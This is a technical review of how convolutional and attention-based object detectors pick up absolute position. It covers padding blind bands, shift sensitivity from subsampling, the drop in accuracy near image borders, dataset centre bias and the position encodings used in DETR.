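Stacking layers extends the effect farther from the edge. If a second layer applies the same filter, an object in cell 2 also disappears, because [0,1,0,0] becomes [1,0,0,0] and then [0,0,0,0]. With m such layers, any object in the first m cells is erased and the rest are kept. On the 20 by 20 map that a backbone produces from a 640-pixel image, every cell is within ten steps of an edge.

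Zero padding can also mark the image border. A filter that subtracts the left neighbour, y[q] = x[q] − x[q−1], turns a uniform bright image, [1,1,1,1], into [1,0,0,0], because the left neighbour of cell 1 is a padded zero. The next layer can move this 1 to cell 2, the layer after that to cell 3, and so on. An edge in the scene would produce the same response, but the padding produces it at the same place in every image. Full convolution with zeros doesn't remove this mark, even though it uses all cells equally often.

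In a black image, the pixels and the padding are both zero, so the first layer can't distinguish them. But layers usually add a bias to their outputs, so black areas tend to have nonzero features by the second layer, where the padding is again zero.

### How far from the edge?

In their first test, Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same image patch at the top left or the bottom right of a larger image and trained a network to classify its location. The network had only one layer, with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling, and it classified the location perfectly.

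They then measured how far from the border this works. They shrank 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, to 56 pixels and pasted each into two opposite corners of a black square 112 pixels wide. They added a black border of 0 to 512 pixels around this square. The networks were BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels across, and two ordinary classifiers with much larger receptive fields, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

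BagNet-33 could classify the location only near the edge, while ResNet-18 could still do so with a border of 128 pixels. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224-pixel images, in which no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the edge, so the effect covers the whole image. Detectors often take larger images. In a 640-pixel image, the centre is 320 pixels from the edge, and the 128-pixel result doesn't show whether the effect reaches that far.

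In the same experiment, networks with random, frozen filters could tell the corners apart only fairly close to the border. Networks with filters trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but not to report location, could do so further from the border. Networks trained from scratch on the location task could do so at the greatest distance.

### The red and green squares

These tests asked for the location. To find out whether a network uses position when the task doesn't require it, Kayhan and van Gemert drew a red and a green square on a black image 32 pixels wide. The task was to say whether red was to the left of green. In the 2,000 training images, the pairs with red on the left were always in the upper half and the other pairs in the lower half, so height predicted the answer as well as colour order did. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. A small network with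 four convolutional layers and global max pooling gave these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Type of convolution | Same positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 0.2% means that the network with valid convolution decided almost entirely by height. The network with ordinary zero padding relied on height nearly as much. Only the positions changed between the two test sets, so this is evidence that the networks used position. Circular padding removed the difference in accuracy between the test sets but lowered accuracy, presumably because a red square to the left of a green one is also to its right once the edges join.

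*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test and found that the result for full convolution depends on the black background. Black pixels have the value zero, so zero padding simply extends the background. On a grey background, zero padding creates a visible edge, and the accuracy of full convolution on swapped positions fell from 89% to 4.8%. Full convolution with replicate padding, which repeats the outermost value, still reached 95%.

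Lin and colleagues also moved both squares together down the image in steps, along 228 paths, and counted how often the prediction changed. A translation-invariant network would never change its prediction, but every version did on at least 18% of the paths. They attribute this to a receptive field that covers the whole image. The stride of 2 in three of the four layers probably also contributes, because it breaks exact equivariance.

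This criticism doesn't affect the main finding that convolutional layers can learn to decide by position, but it undermines the claim that full convolution with zeros prevents this on ordinary images. Lin and colleagues themselves add that full convolution may still improve translation invariance.

### Reading position out of a trained network

In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether a network trained to name objects also records where they are, even though it has no obvious need to. They froze two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained a probe, a single 3 by 3 convolution without padding, on their features. The probe's target was the same for every photograph, for example a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. Because the target is unrelated to the photograph's content, the probe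 can match it well only if the features contain position information.

The score is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the target's, which is 1 if both have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. For the left-to-right target, the probe scored 0.01 on raw pixels, 0.74 on VGG16's features and 0.93 on ResNet-152's. With ResNet-152, it scored 0.99 on completely black images, so it can't have been relying on typical scenes, such as sky at the top.

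Position was easier to read from deeper layers. The correlation rose from 0.10 at VGG16's first stage to 0.66 at its fifth, which fits the idea that stacked layers carry border effects inward. Deeper stages also generally have more channels for the probe to use, but the correlation still rose between the fourth stage (0.61) and the fifth, which have the same number of channels.

Islam and colleagues then removed all padding from VGG16, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They didn't retrain the network, so part of the drop may have come from giving its filters inputs unlike those they had learned from. A second comparison avoided this problem by letting the probe read raw pixels and adding zero padding to the probe itself. The correlation rose from 0.01 without padding to 0.27 with one row of zeros around the image and 0.40 with two.

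Padding the input of a 3 by 3 filter with two rows of zeros on every side gives full convolution, which Kayhan and van Gemert recommend for hiding position. The two results are compatible because photographs seldom have black edges, so a wider band of zeros makes the border easier to detect. In the red-green test, the backgrounds were black, so the zeros were indistinguishable from them.

The training task also matters. The researchers trained the same kind of network on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and on finding the most eye-catching object in a picture. The correlation was 0.98 for segmentation and 0.97 for finding the object, compared with 0.74 for the classifier. Detectors also have to locate objects, so their backbones might resemble these networks more than a classifier, but the experiment didn't include a detector.

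### Does the type of padding matter?

In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a separate five-layer classifier for each type of padding, so that each was tested with the padding it was trained with. The left-to-right correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, about 0.21 with both replicate padding and reflect padding (which mirrors the image at its edge), and 0.20 with no padding. They suggest circular padding comes second because the values usually jump where opposite sides of the image meet.

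The network without padding encoded the least position information in this test but relied on position the most in the red-green test. The probe has to reconstruct a smooth map over the whole image, and the constant mark that padding leaves at the edge helps it do so. Without padding, objects near the border still affect fewer outputs, which can be enough to distinguish two locations.

Lin and colleagues doubt that the probe can rank types of padding. They trained five networks for each setting and found that the probe's score varied more between networks with the same setting than between types of padding. For ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.33 with zeros, 0.29 with reflection and 0.35 with replication, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Their target was a bright spot in the centre of the frame. For the same kind of target, the 2020 experiment reported 0.94 with the deeper ResNet-152,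 so the score seems to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

They proposed a direct measurement instead. They took 480 satellite images, each 2,048 pixels wide, and cropped them to the network's input size. They then ran the network on each crop twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the real surroundings in its place:

```
pattern = average over images of |features with real surroundings
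                                  − features with padding|
```

Dividing the average size of this difference by how much the features vary across the map gives a signal-to-noise ratio. For ResNet-50 with zero padding, this ratio rose from 0.09 before training to 0.82 after. With reflect padding, it rose from 0.03 to 0.70. Lin and colleagues then tried padding with random values drawn to match the nearby image, which should leave no fixed mark to learn, and the ratio still rose from 0.03 to 0.66. So training seems to contribute much more to the pattern than the choice of padding does.

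The formula averages absolute differences, however, so errors near the border that vary from image to image also count towards the pattern. A large value therefore shows that padding disturbs the features, but it is only partial evidence that padding leaves a stable signal that later layers could use to work out location. Lin and colleagues also note that the measure depends on the architecture, so it can't show whether one backbone encodes more position information than another.

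### What global pooling leaves behind

Position information can survive the global averaging at the end of many classifiers, even though averaging combines all locations. If one channel responds only to objects on the left and another only to objects on the right, which channel has the higher average shows which side the object is on.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that a network can learn such a code. They placed small photographs in one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and trained a network to predict which cell. The network ended in global averaging, with one output channel for each cell, and it was right every time. In a second network, they shuffled the channels at random between the averaging and a final prediction layer. Accuracy was only 21%, compared with 2% for guessing. Shuffling did much less damage to object recognition, where it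 lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Because both location networks were trained to predict position, the experiment shows that averaging can preserve this information, but not whether an ordinary classifier keeps it.

### From encoding to use

Removing padding often makes a network worse. In the 2020 experiments, VGG16's average IoU over classes on a segmentation benchmark was 23.1 with padding and 12.3 without. This drop does not prove that the network needed position, because removing padding also shrinks the feature maps at every layer and makes the filters cover the border poorly.

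A later comparison in *Position, Padding and Predictions* helps separate these causes. On street scenes, a segmentation network scored 74.0 with zero padding, 73.9 with reflect padding and 69.1 with no padding. Reflect padding keeps the maps at full size without adding a border of zeros, so most of the drop without padding probably has little to do with the missing zeros. Zero padding had a slightly larger advantage over reflect padding in the outermost 5% of the image, where it scored 72.6 against 71.9.

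"Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye" describes a more direct test on the same street scenes. Islam and colleagues ranked the network's 2,048 channels by how much their averaged features differed between each image and its mirror image, then set the top-ranked channels to zero in the trained network. Removing 500 of them lowered the score from 74.0 to 64.7, whereas removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5. Removing channels that responded more to pedestrians on the left also hurt performance on the left half of the image more than removing channels that responded more to pedestrians on the right.

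This suggests that the segmentation network uses position. But the ranking favours channels with large values, because these can change the most, and removing strong channels may hurt performance more than removing random ones, whatever they encode. The comparison of left and right channels is less open to this objection, but the differences were small. Removing ten channels lowered performance by 0.6 points in one case and 0.08 in the other.

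Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for individual filters that detect the padding. They compared each filter's activations along the four borders of the feature map with those in the centre. An ordinary edge filter also responds to the step between image and padding, so they required the border activations to differ even from the most extreme ones in the centre. About 2% of the filters in three ImageNet classifiers met this criterion, including 81 in ResNet-50. Most responded to just one side, usually the bottom.

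One ResNet-50 filter shows the inward spread described earlier. It responds in the second row from the top, and the response disappears when reflect padding replaces the zeros throughout the network. The filter's 3 by 3 window doesn't touch the padding in that row, so its information about the border must come from an earlier layer.

To measure the effect on predictions, they switched only the 81 filters in ResNet-50 to reflect padding. The total probability that the network assigned to "cheetah" over the whole test set rose by 10%, and the total for "drum" fell by 9%, so padding had counted as evidence against cheetahs and for drums. Switching 81 other filters, chosen at random from the same layers, had little effect on most classes. Switching the original 81 changed few labels, even among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most. Only 67 of those received a different label, which means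 ResNet-50 uses the border mostly to make small adjustments to its confidence.

Small adjustments could matter more in a detector, where a slightly lower score can push an object below the confidence threshold. Kayhan and van Gemert also point out that Faster R-CNN crops features after the backbone has processed the whole image, so the features inside a proposal can encode absolute position. The older R-CNN prevented this by cropping the pixels before extracting features.

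Nearly all of these experiments, however, tested classifiers and segmentation networks. The strongest evidence that networks use position comes from the red and green squares, where position predicted the answer perfectly, which it rarely does in a detector's training images. *Padding Aware Neurons* leaves the effect on object detection open. Islam and colleagues repeated their channel removal on a pedestrian detector, in their paper's supplement, and other researchers have found blind spots in a traffic-light detector. But most of the evidence shows that position can be learned by convolutional networks or decoded from them, and doesn't establish that detectors rely on it.

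## Do detectors miss objects because of where they stand?

A detector can miss an object purely because of its position. Padding can leave a band of the image in which the detector misses objects, and coarse sampling can make a score change when an object moves by one pixel. Detectors also tend to do worse near the borders of photographs, but the objects there differ from those in the centre, so position may not be the cause of the drop.

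### A traffic light that disappears

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, investigated a detector that found a small traffic light with a high score in one frame of a driving video and missed it in the next. The light was visible in both frames and had only moved slightly up or down in the image. The detector was an SSD, a one-stage convolutional design. It detects small objects on a grid of 45 by 80 cells, using 512 feature maps from its eleventh convolutional layer.

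When they averaged these maps over the whole test set, they saw lines near the borders that matched nothing in the scenes. To remove the scene content, they gave the network an all-zero image and averaged the activations in each layer. The first layer's map was uniform. In the second layer, where the padding was still zero but the features were not, the map had a border one cell wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. The border grew thicker in later layers and broke up into several lines, which spread inwards from the eighth layer on.

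These lines affected the scores. On the image of zeros, the SSD correctly chose "background" everywhere, but in a band near the top the background score was unusually high and the traffic-light score unusually low. The SSD therefore needs stronger local evidence to detect a real light in that band than to detect the same light elsewhere.

Alsallakh and colleagues checked this on a road scene with a clearly visible traffic light. Inside the band, the light scored 7%, far below the threshold for reporting it. When they shifted the scene up or down to move the light out of the band, the score was high again. They then made a series of images, each with one traffic light at a different location, mapped the scores, and found that the detector failed exactly where the band was.

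The network therefore uses position in the sense defined earlier, since its output changes when the light moves. That doesn't mean it learned a useful rule. Alsallakh and colleagues treat the band as a defect, and their results with a different type of padding support this. Mirror padding fills the border with copies of the nearest cells instead of zeros. With it, the scores were nearly even across the image, including the former blind band, apart from a regular ripple caused by the spacing of the anchors. They also retrained the detector with mirror padding and compared the AP:

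| IoU threshold | AP with zero padding | AP with mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

Removing the band raised the AP at every threshold on test images from the same source. If the band had been a useful rule about where traffic lights appear, the AP should have fallen. The gain was 3.0 points at a threshold of 0.2 and 7.4 points at 0.5, so much of it probably came from more accurate boxes rather than from detecting lights that the old detector had missed entirely. This fits their finding that the lines also distort the predicted boxes. However, the AP covers the whole test set, so it doesn't show how many lights in the blind band the new detector recovered.

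### Padding on one side only

Zero padding adds the same number of zeros on every side, so the four borders might be expected to look alike. Alsallakh and colleagues trace the difference to the layers that shrink the feature map by moving the filter two cells at a time (a stride of 2). Here is a filter three cells wide on a map of four cells and a map of five, with 0 for the padding and the other digits for the cell numbers:

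```
4 cells:   0 | 1 2 3 4 | 0       windows: (0 1 2) (2 3 4)
5 cells:   0 | 1 2 3 4 5 | 0     windows: (0 1 2) (2 3 4) (4 5 0)
```

On the map of four cells, the filter never reaches the zero on the right. Because it covers zeros only on its left side during training, it can learn lopsided weights.

A downsampling layer uses the padding on both sides of a map n cells wide only if n = 2m − 1, where m is the width of its output. Equivalently, n − 1 = 2(m − 1), so each such layer halves n − 1. Image classifiers such as ResNet and MobileNet have five of these layers, so their input width must be one more than a multiple of 32. An input 225 pixels wide gives maps of 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 cells. The usual 224 pixels give an even width before each of the five layers, so the padding is uneven every time. VGG networks instead shrink their maps by pooling two cells at a time without padding, so their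 input width must be a multiple of 32, such as 224.

Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers on 225-pixel images. The extra pixels were a strip of constant value on a randomly chosen side, so they added no information. The filters became much more symmetric, and accuracy rose in all five networks, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. They suggest that uneven padding may partly explain why Islam and colleagues, and Kayhan and van Gemert, found position information in convolutional networks, since the input sizes in those experiments also cause uneven padding.

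It is less clear how much uneven padding contributed to the blind band. Switching to mirror padding removed the band even though the input size still caused uneven padding. Traffic lights remained harder to detect at the right and bottom borders, which Alsallakh and colleagues attribute to the uneven padding.

### A shift of one pixel

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured how much a detector's results change when the whole image moves slightly. They placed each of COCO's 5,000 validation images on a black canvas one pixel wider and taller than the image, which allows four positions. They then looked for the positions, one per image, that gave the highest AP over the whole set, and for those that gave the lowest.

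AP ranks the detections from all images together, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Testing every combination would take 4^5000, or 2^10,000, computations of AP. Manfredi and Wang instead went through the images one at a time, choosing the best position for each while keeping the others fixed. The results at an IoU threshold of 0.5 were:

| Detector | No shift | Worst positions | Best positions | Difference |
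|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

Each detector's scores differ by about as much as the scores of different detectors do. In one example, RetinaNet called the same animal an elephant at one position and a cow at the other. But the table compares extremes that Manfredi and Wang selected separately for each image, so shifting every image by one pixel in the same direction would not lower the score by five points. The score without a shift lies roughly halfway between the extremes.

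The difference grew to 21.5 points when RetinaNet was tested on 100 images with shifts of up to 15 pixels. This doesn't show that larger shifts are worse, because each image had 256 possible positions instead of four. The best of 256 results will usually beat the best of four even if a large shift does no more harm than a small one.

One cause of this sensitivity is subsampling, the step in which a layer keeps only some of its cells. Suppose a layer keeps cells 1, 3 and 5 of a six-cell map that contains a single bright spot. Moving the spot by one cell can erase it. Blurring the map first, so that each cell becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, prevents this:

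| Method | Spot in cell 3 | Spot in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cells 1, 3 and 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur, then keep cells 1, 3 and 5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Engineers call this error aliasing, and it occurs when the sampling is too coarse for the detail in the signal. After blurring, the results still differ, but their total is the same. When Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with a blur before each subsampling step, the one-pixel difference fell from 5.1 to 3.4 for RetinaNet and from 6.4 to 4.6 for Faster R-CNN. Subsampling therefore explains part of the sensitivity, but most of it remained after the blur was added. Giving CenterNet an output grid as fine as the input image only lowered its difference from 8.1 to 7.6.

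Subsampling makes a detector's score for an object depend on how the object lines up with the sampling grid, so the detector can miss it at one pixel position and find it at the next. The same alignments recur all over the image, so subsampling doesn't by itself favour the centre over the edge.

Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022) isolated this kind of dependence in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*. They trained a convolutional text detector to find a white × on a black background, placing the × only at every fourth pixel position. When they then moved the × one pixel at a time, the strongest response rose and fell between 0.4 and 1.0, repeating every four pixels. Averaging neighbouring cells before subsampling removed most of this variation. The training positions set the four-pixel period, but a translation-equivariant network would have responded equally to every position, including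 those absent from training.

Averaging helped less on photographs of signs and other text. Glitzner and colleagues shifted images up to 16 pixels left or right, using only images in which all the text stayed in view. They scored the detector by the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best and worst results differed by 12.9 points on one benchmark and 21.7 on a harder one. Averaging reduced these gaps only to 11.8 and 17.6 points. The training had already included shifted images, so that common remedy didn't solve the problem either.

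### From the centre to the border

Detectors tend to do worse towards the edge of a photograph, and blind bands and subsampling errors don't explain why. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this drop with zone precision, which is the ordinary AP computed using only the real objects and detections whose centres lie in a given zone. In one example with an inner and an outer zone, GFocal, a one-stage convolutional detector, scored 15.4 points higher in the inner zone on Pascal VOC.

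For a finer comparison, they divided the image into four nested rings, each a tenth of the image's width and height thick, and a central rectangle. GFocal's scores were:

| Zone | Share of the image | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost ring | 36% | 34.3 | 31.1 |
| Second ring | 28% | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| Third ring | 20% | 42.5 | 39.4 |
| Fourth ring | 12% | 46.6 | 38.5 |
| Centre | 4% | 56.1 | 43.8 |
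| Whole image | 100% | 52.2 | 40.1 |

Zheng and colleagues compared 13 models on COCO, and all of them did worst in the outermost ring of the image and best in the centre. DETR and GFocal both had an overall AP of 40.1, but the gap was 15.9 points for DETR and 12.7 for GFocal. They suggest that attention may favour central objects, but they didn't test this.

A detector can have lower zone precision in one area without missing a larger share of the objects there. Suppose it finds 80 of 100 objects in a central area and draws 20 false boxes, for a precision of 0.80. In a border area of the same size with only 25 objects, it finds 20 and again draws 20 false boxes. Recall is 0.80 in both areas, but precision in the border area is only 0.50, which lowers the AP. Since photographs usually have fewer objects near the border, this could account for some of the gap between border and center.

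Objects in the centre also tend to be larger, and detectors find large objects more easily. Zheng and colleagues controlled for this by sorting the objects into narrow size ranges, computing the zone precision within each range and averaging the results. The gap between the centre and the outermost ring stayed above 10 points for all three detectors they tested, so size can't be the main explanation. But this comparison doesn't control for other differences, such as whether the frame cuts off part of the object.

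### Moving objects onto a grid

To test the effect of position itself, Zheng and colleagues cropped all 14,976 objects from the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, scaled them to the same size and arranged them in 3 by 3 grids on black images 600 pixels wide. GFocal scored 27.8 in the middle cell, its lowest score, and 32.7 in the top left cell. A detector that favoured the centre should have scored highest in the middle cell. Zheng and colleagues conclude that absolute position hardly influences the drop near the border.

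They then divided the objects into two groups by their position in the original photographs and tested each group on a separate grid. In every cell, objects from the centre of a photograph scored higher than objects from the border. The pattern held on all five datasets, which also included face masks, fruit and safety helmets.

Zheng and colleagues found further evidence for this in the detector's features. They averaged the features of each object and measured the distances between groups, separately for each class and size range. Central objects in the test set were closer to central objects in the training set than to border objects there, and border objects were closer to other border objects. From this they conclude that the gap comes from what they call data patterns, meaning differences between the objects that photographers place in the centre and those that end up near the border.

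The separate grids are the strongest evidence for this, because the difficulty moved with the objects. Zheng and colleagues describe the differences as imperceptible to people, but some are probably easy to see. If the frame cuts off half a car, the crop still shows half a car when centered on a black image. Distant or blurred objects also look blurred when enlarged to the standard size.

### Does the grid rule out position?

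The grid test gives weaker evidence about position than the number of objects suggests. Zheng and colleagues don't describe moving each object through all nine cells. If they placed each object once, every cell held a different set of 1,664 objects, or about 83 per class on average across 20 classes. Some of the 4.9-point difference between the middle and top left cells could then come from differences between the sets. The cells' surroundings also differ, because the middle cell has eight neighbouring objects and a corner cell has three.

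Zheng and colleagues report that an earlier study by Gergely and colleagues shifted 100 images and found worse results for objects close to the border. They point out that their own sample is much larger, but a larger sample only averages out the differences between objects. Shifting an image removes those differences, because it compares the same objects in two places.

The grid also leaves out the outermost ring of the image, where detectors did worst. That ring covers only the 10% of the width closest to the edge. An object in the middle of an outer cell is 100 pixels from the edge of a 600-pixel image, or 17% of the width, which puts it in the second ring. A detector's failure to find objects close to the edge could therefore go unnoticed.

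A black canvas removes most of the scene context, which helps isolate position but makes the images very unlike photographs. The scores of 27.8 and 32.7 are far below GFocal's 52.2 on ordinary Pascal VOC images. If a detector has learned that boats surrounded by water appear low in the frame, it may not apply that rule on a black background.

Averaging over classes can also hide a detector's dependence on position. If the detector is more likely to detect aeroplanes near the top of the image and boats near the bottom, the two effects can cancel out in the mean.

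Zone precision also doesn't measure drops in confidence that preserve the order of the scores, because AP depends only on that order. Suppose a detector lowers every logit for a class in one cell by 1 because that class was rare there in training. Two real objects and one false detection that would have had logits of 2, 1 and 0 now have 1, 0 and −1. This doesn't change their order, so the cell's AP stays the same. But at a confidence threshold of 0.6, the detector would have reported both objects without the change (0.88 and 0.73) and now reports only one (0.73 and 0.50).

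This applies to the rings as well. A position prior that is roughly constant within a ring can't produce the measured drop in zone precision, which supports the view that the drop has another cause. But for the same reason, neither the rings nor the grid can rule out such a prior. A detector with one could still miss objects near the border when a working system uses a fixed threshold.

### Where objects appear in datasets

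Some detection datasets contain a position pattern that detectors could learn. In *HiddenObjects*, Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues (2026) plotted the centres of the boxes in several datasets. The centres were strongly concentrated in the middle of the image in COCO, Pascal VOC 2012 and ImageNet's detection set, but not in ADE20K, a dataset of whole scenes. Schouten and colleagues attribute this concentration to photographers' habit of centring their subject, which *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls photographer bias.

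An object's position can also indicate its class. Schouten and colleagues used an image generator to insert objects at many places in photographs and kept the insertions that a detector recognised. The kites they kept were mostly near the top of the image, while the benches and boats were mostly near the bottom. These patterns reflect the biases of the generator and the detector as well as those of real photographs, so they only illustrate what a detector could learn.

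Images taken from above don't always avoid the bias. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) found central clustering in VisDrone, a set of drone images, as well as in COCO and a set of indoor scenes, and attributed it to how people position the camera. Manfredi and Wang had used a different aerial dataset, DOTA, reasoning that its objects have no particular arrangement in the frame. The differences from one-pixel shifts were 4.8 to 5.8 points on DOTA and 5.1 to 8.1 on COCO, so they concluded that photographer bias is not a major cause of sensitivity to small shifts. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results are weak evidence about a learned position prior, because such a prior would change gradually across the image and a one-pixel shift would hardly alter its effect.

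Zheng and colleagues compared the distribution of objects with detection quality more directly. They divided the image into an 11 by 11 grid and found a moderate rank correlation, above 0.45, between the number of object centres in a square and its zone precision. The correlation could arise because the detector learned a prior, because it had less practice with objects typical of the border, or simply because AP is lower where objects are rare.

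Zheng and colleagues also changed how many positive examples each zone supplied during training. An anchor counts as a positive example if it overlaps a real object enough, so requiring more overlap in one zone reduced the number there. Fewer positive examples near the border widened the gap, and fewer in the centre could reverse it. If central and border objects looked alike and the network had no information about position, a change in one zone should have affected all zones equally. The result therefore means that the objects differ, that the network has information about position, or both. It also shows that the amount of training in each zone matters, and Zheng and colleagues based a remedy on this.

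### Telling a fault from a learned prior

The possible causes predict different results when an object moves:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Padding fault | Low scores in a fixed band, even where objects were common in training |
| Subsampling | Scores that rise and fall over a few pixels, with no trend from centre to edge |
| Learned position prior | Scores that follow how often each class appeared in each place in training |
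| Differences between objects | Some objects are harder to detect wherever they are |

A learned prior should also matter most when the local evidence is weak. If the prior lowers the logit by 1, a clear object with a logit of 4 drops from a score of 0.98 to 0.95, and the detector still reports it. An unclear object with a logit of 0 drops from 0.50 to 0.27, which could put it below the threshold. A test with large, sharp objects can therefore fail to reveal a prior that affects objects that are small or obscured by fog.

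The traffic-light detector's behavior is consistent with a padding fault. Its scores were low inside the band but high again when the scene moved up or down. Traffic lights are unlikely to be that much rarer in one narrow strip of road scenes than just above and below it.

Changing the padding isn't enough to distinguish a fault from a learned prior. A network can use the mark left by the padding to work out position, so removing that mark could also remove the prior. Researchers should therefore also retrain the same detector on images with the objects in different places. A learned prior should follow the new distribution, while a band caused mainly by padding should stay near the same border.

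To address the general drop near the border, Zheng and colleagues changed the padding in GFocal's head by replacing its convolutions with full convolutions, which Kayhan and van Gemert had recommended for hiding position from the network. On COCO, the gap between the centre and the outermost ring shrank from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but only because the centre lost more than the border did. Overall AP fell from 40.1 to 38.6. They changed only the head, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop near the border comes from padding.

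## Where does position enter detectors built on attention?

Attention treats the feature map as an unordered collection of cells, whereas a convolution combines a cell's neighbours in a fixed arrangement. Designers therefore have to add coordinates to attention. These coordinates are the most direct way for absolute position to enter an attention-based detector, although the backbone can supply it too.

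### Attention without coordinates

In an attention layer, each element that gathers information has a query vector Q. Each cell it can read has a key vector K and a value vector V. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

```
weight of cell j for element i:   α[i,j] = exp(Q[i]·K[j] / √d) / Z[i]
output for element i:             Σ α[i,j] V[j]      (sum over all cells j)
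```

Here d is the length of the vectors, and Z[i] is the sum of the exponentials over all cells. In self-attention, the cells gather information from one another, while in cross-attention, DETR's object queries gather information from the cells. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the cells does not change what an object query gathers from them.

In the four-cell image used earlier, the cow's cell has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. If the comparison gives 3 for the cow's cell and 0 for the rest, the cow's weight is e³/(e³ + 3) = 0.87, so the output is 0.87 wherever the cow stands. That may be enough to tell that the image contains a cow, but not where to draw a box around it.

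A position encoding solves this. It is a vector p for each cell that depends only on the cell's place, and the network adds it to the cell's features x. Leaving out the learned matrices, the comparison becomes:

```
(x[i] + p[i])·(x[j] + p[j]) = x[i]·x[j] + x[i]·p[j] + p[i]·x[j] + p[i]·p[j]
```

The last term is the same for every image, so it gives an element a fixed preference for certain places, somewhat like the per-position weights of a fully connected head. If an object query has a preference of 2 for cell 1, a cow in cell 1 now gives an output of 0.98, and the same cow in cell 4 gives 0.68. The detector computes both the box and the class score from this output, so a preference that helps it locate objects can also change its confidence.

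### Object queries in DETR

In DETR, Carion and colleagues encode position with sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They add these encodings to the queries and keys at every attention layer, but not to the values, so the encodings affect which cells an object query attends to but do not directly change the information it receives from them. The 100 object queries are themselves learned position encodings and are the same for every image.

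Carion and colleagues plotted the centre of every box that 20 of the object queries predicted on COCO's validation images. Each query specialised in certain areas and box sizes, usually in several combinations of the two. Almost all of them also predicted boxes that span the whole image, which are common in COCO. The queries therefore learned something about where objects appear and how large they are. But the plots don't show how a query's confidence varies with position, so they aren't evidence that a cow gets a lower score in an unusual place.

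Carion and colleagues also trained versions of DETR with different encodings:

| Encodings of the cells | Object queries added | AP | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once, at the input | 32.8 | 55.2 |
| Waves, once at the input | Once, at the input | 39.2 | 60.0 |
| Waves, in the decoder only | At every layer | 39.3 | 60.3 |
| Learned, at every layer | At every layer | 39.6 | 60.7 |
| Waves, at every layer | At every layer | 40.6 | 61.6 |

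The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because object queries are handled the same way in both. Without encodings, AP falls by 16%, but AP at an IoU of 0.5 falls by only 8%. The encodings seem to help more with placing the box accurately than with finding the object.

The remaining 32.8 AP is surprising because, without encodings, the transformer receives an unordered set of feature vectors, yet it has to predict coordinates relative to the whole image. The location information must therefore come from the feature vectors. They may carry it from DETR's convolutional backbone, a ResNet with zero padding, since Islam and colleagues decoded position from that kind of network. Carion and colleagues don't discuss this explanation. If it is right, DETR would not be using position as a shortcut, because predicting a box requires it.

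Carion and colleagues also tested DETR on images with many objects of one class. It found all 24 giraffes in an image they had assembled, although no COCO training image has more than 13. They conclude that no object query is strongly tied to one class. In a second test, they repeated a picture of one object on a 10 by 10 grid and hid randomly chosen cells. DETR found every object when up to 50 were visible, but only about 30 when all 100 were visible.

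The grid test is fairly good evidence against a strict rule such as "no giraffes near the top", because the visible objects were scattered over the whole frame. It does little to rule out a mild prior, which would rarely make DETR miss a clear object. DETR's training also applied random crops to half of the images, which moves objects around the frame and should weaken such a prior.

### Giving each query a place

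DETR took 500 passes over the data to train, and several research groups tried to shorten this by tying each object query to a place in the image. *DAB-DETR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) mapped the last term in the sum above, the fixed preferences of DETR's queries. Some had two or more peaks in different parts of the image and others were almost uniform, so a DETR query is only loosely tied to a place.

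Liu and colleagues suspected that the multiple peaks slowed training. They first ruled out that the queries were simply hard to learn, because a new model that reused the queries of a trained DETR learned only slightly faster, and only early on. They then replaced each query with a box, defined by its centre, width and height. Attention peaks around the centre of the box and spreads according to its size, and each layer corrects the box. This detector reached 42.2 AP after 50 passes, against 42.0 for DETR after 500, though it also used 300 queries instead of 100.

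Other designs tie queries to places in different ways:

- Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, compute a reference point from each query. The query reads only 128 sampled points around it, and the head predicts the box centre relative to it.
- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor DETR*, build queries from anchor points, so that each query focuses on objects near its point.
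- *SAP-DETR* (2022) assigns each query its own region of a fixed grid.
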